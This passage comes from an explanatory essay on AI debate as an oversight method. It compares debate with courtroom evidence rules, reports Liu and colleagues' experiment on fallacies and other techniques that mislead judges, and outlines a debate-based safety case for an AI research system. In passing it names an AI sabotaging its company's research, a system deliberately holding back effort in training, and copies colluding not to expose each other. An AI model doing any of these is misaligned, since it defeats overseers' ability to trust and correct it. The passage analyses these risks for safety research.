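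One objection is that some of these rules, such as lawyer–client privilege and the exclusion of illegally seized evidence, serve goals other than finding the truth. Neither gives an AI debater a good reason to withhold a fact. Other rules suit trials with live witnesses but would work badly elsewhere. A strict ban on second-hand statements, for example, would stop a debater from citing most scientific papers. A debater could also fool the mediator, or the mediator could remove a good argument because it resembles a bad one.

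Designers may do better to test which arguments mislead judges on questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues tested logical fallacies, jargon, extra length and anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to rely too much on what they hear first. The estimated effects ranged from 7 to 11 percentage points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the experiment can't show which technique a mediator should ban first. People who noticed which side was using a technique were less likely to choose that side, but only 30 percent identified it correctly.

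Liu and colleagues' participants also explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might therefore help, although the participants who focused on it may already have been better at solving cases.

### Arguing that a system is safe

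Before relying on a system trained by debate, a company would need reasons to think that the training had worked. A safety case is a structured argument that a system won't cause serious harm in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. It rests on four claims:

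- Training has made the system good at debate.
- A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The system will stay honest while the company uses it, because training continues.
- The company can tolerate some mistakes.

Experience with courts casts the most doubt on the second claim. It holds only if honesty wins under the protocol, the debaters have enough computing power to find each other's errors, and the judges have no weaknesses that the debaters can exploit.

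The first claim is also hard to establish, because a system might deliberately avoid trying its best arguments in training, or two copies might settle into a habit of not exposing each other. The sketch therefore calls for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the system has tried enough strategies that it couldn't do much better with another. In a post with the same title, UK AISI explains that such guarantees, together with a correct training reward, would limit how often the system errs in use. Researchers have ideas for obtaining these guarantees but don't yet know whether any will work.

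The fourth claim means a company could use the argument only for work in which a few bad actions can't cause a disaster, so average honesty is enough. This might include a research assistant whose results other people will check, but it would exclude a system making one irreversible decision. Such a system is more like a jury in a murder trial, where a good average record doesn't help a person who is wrongly convicted.
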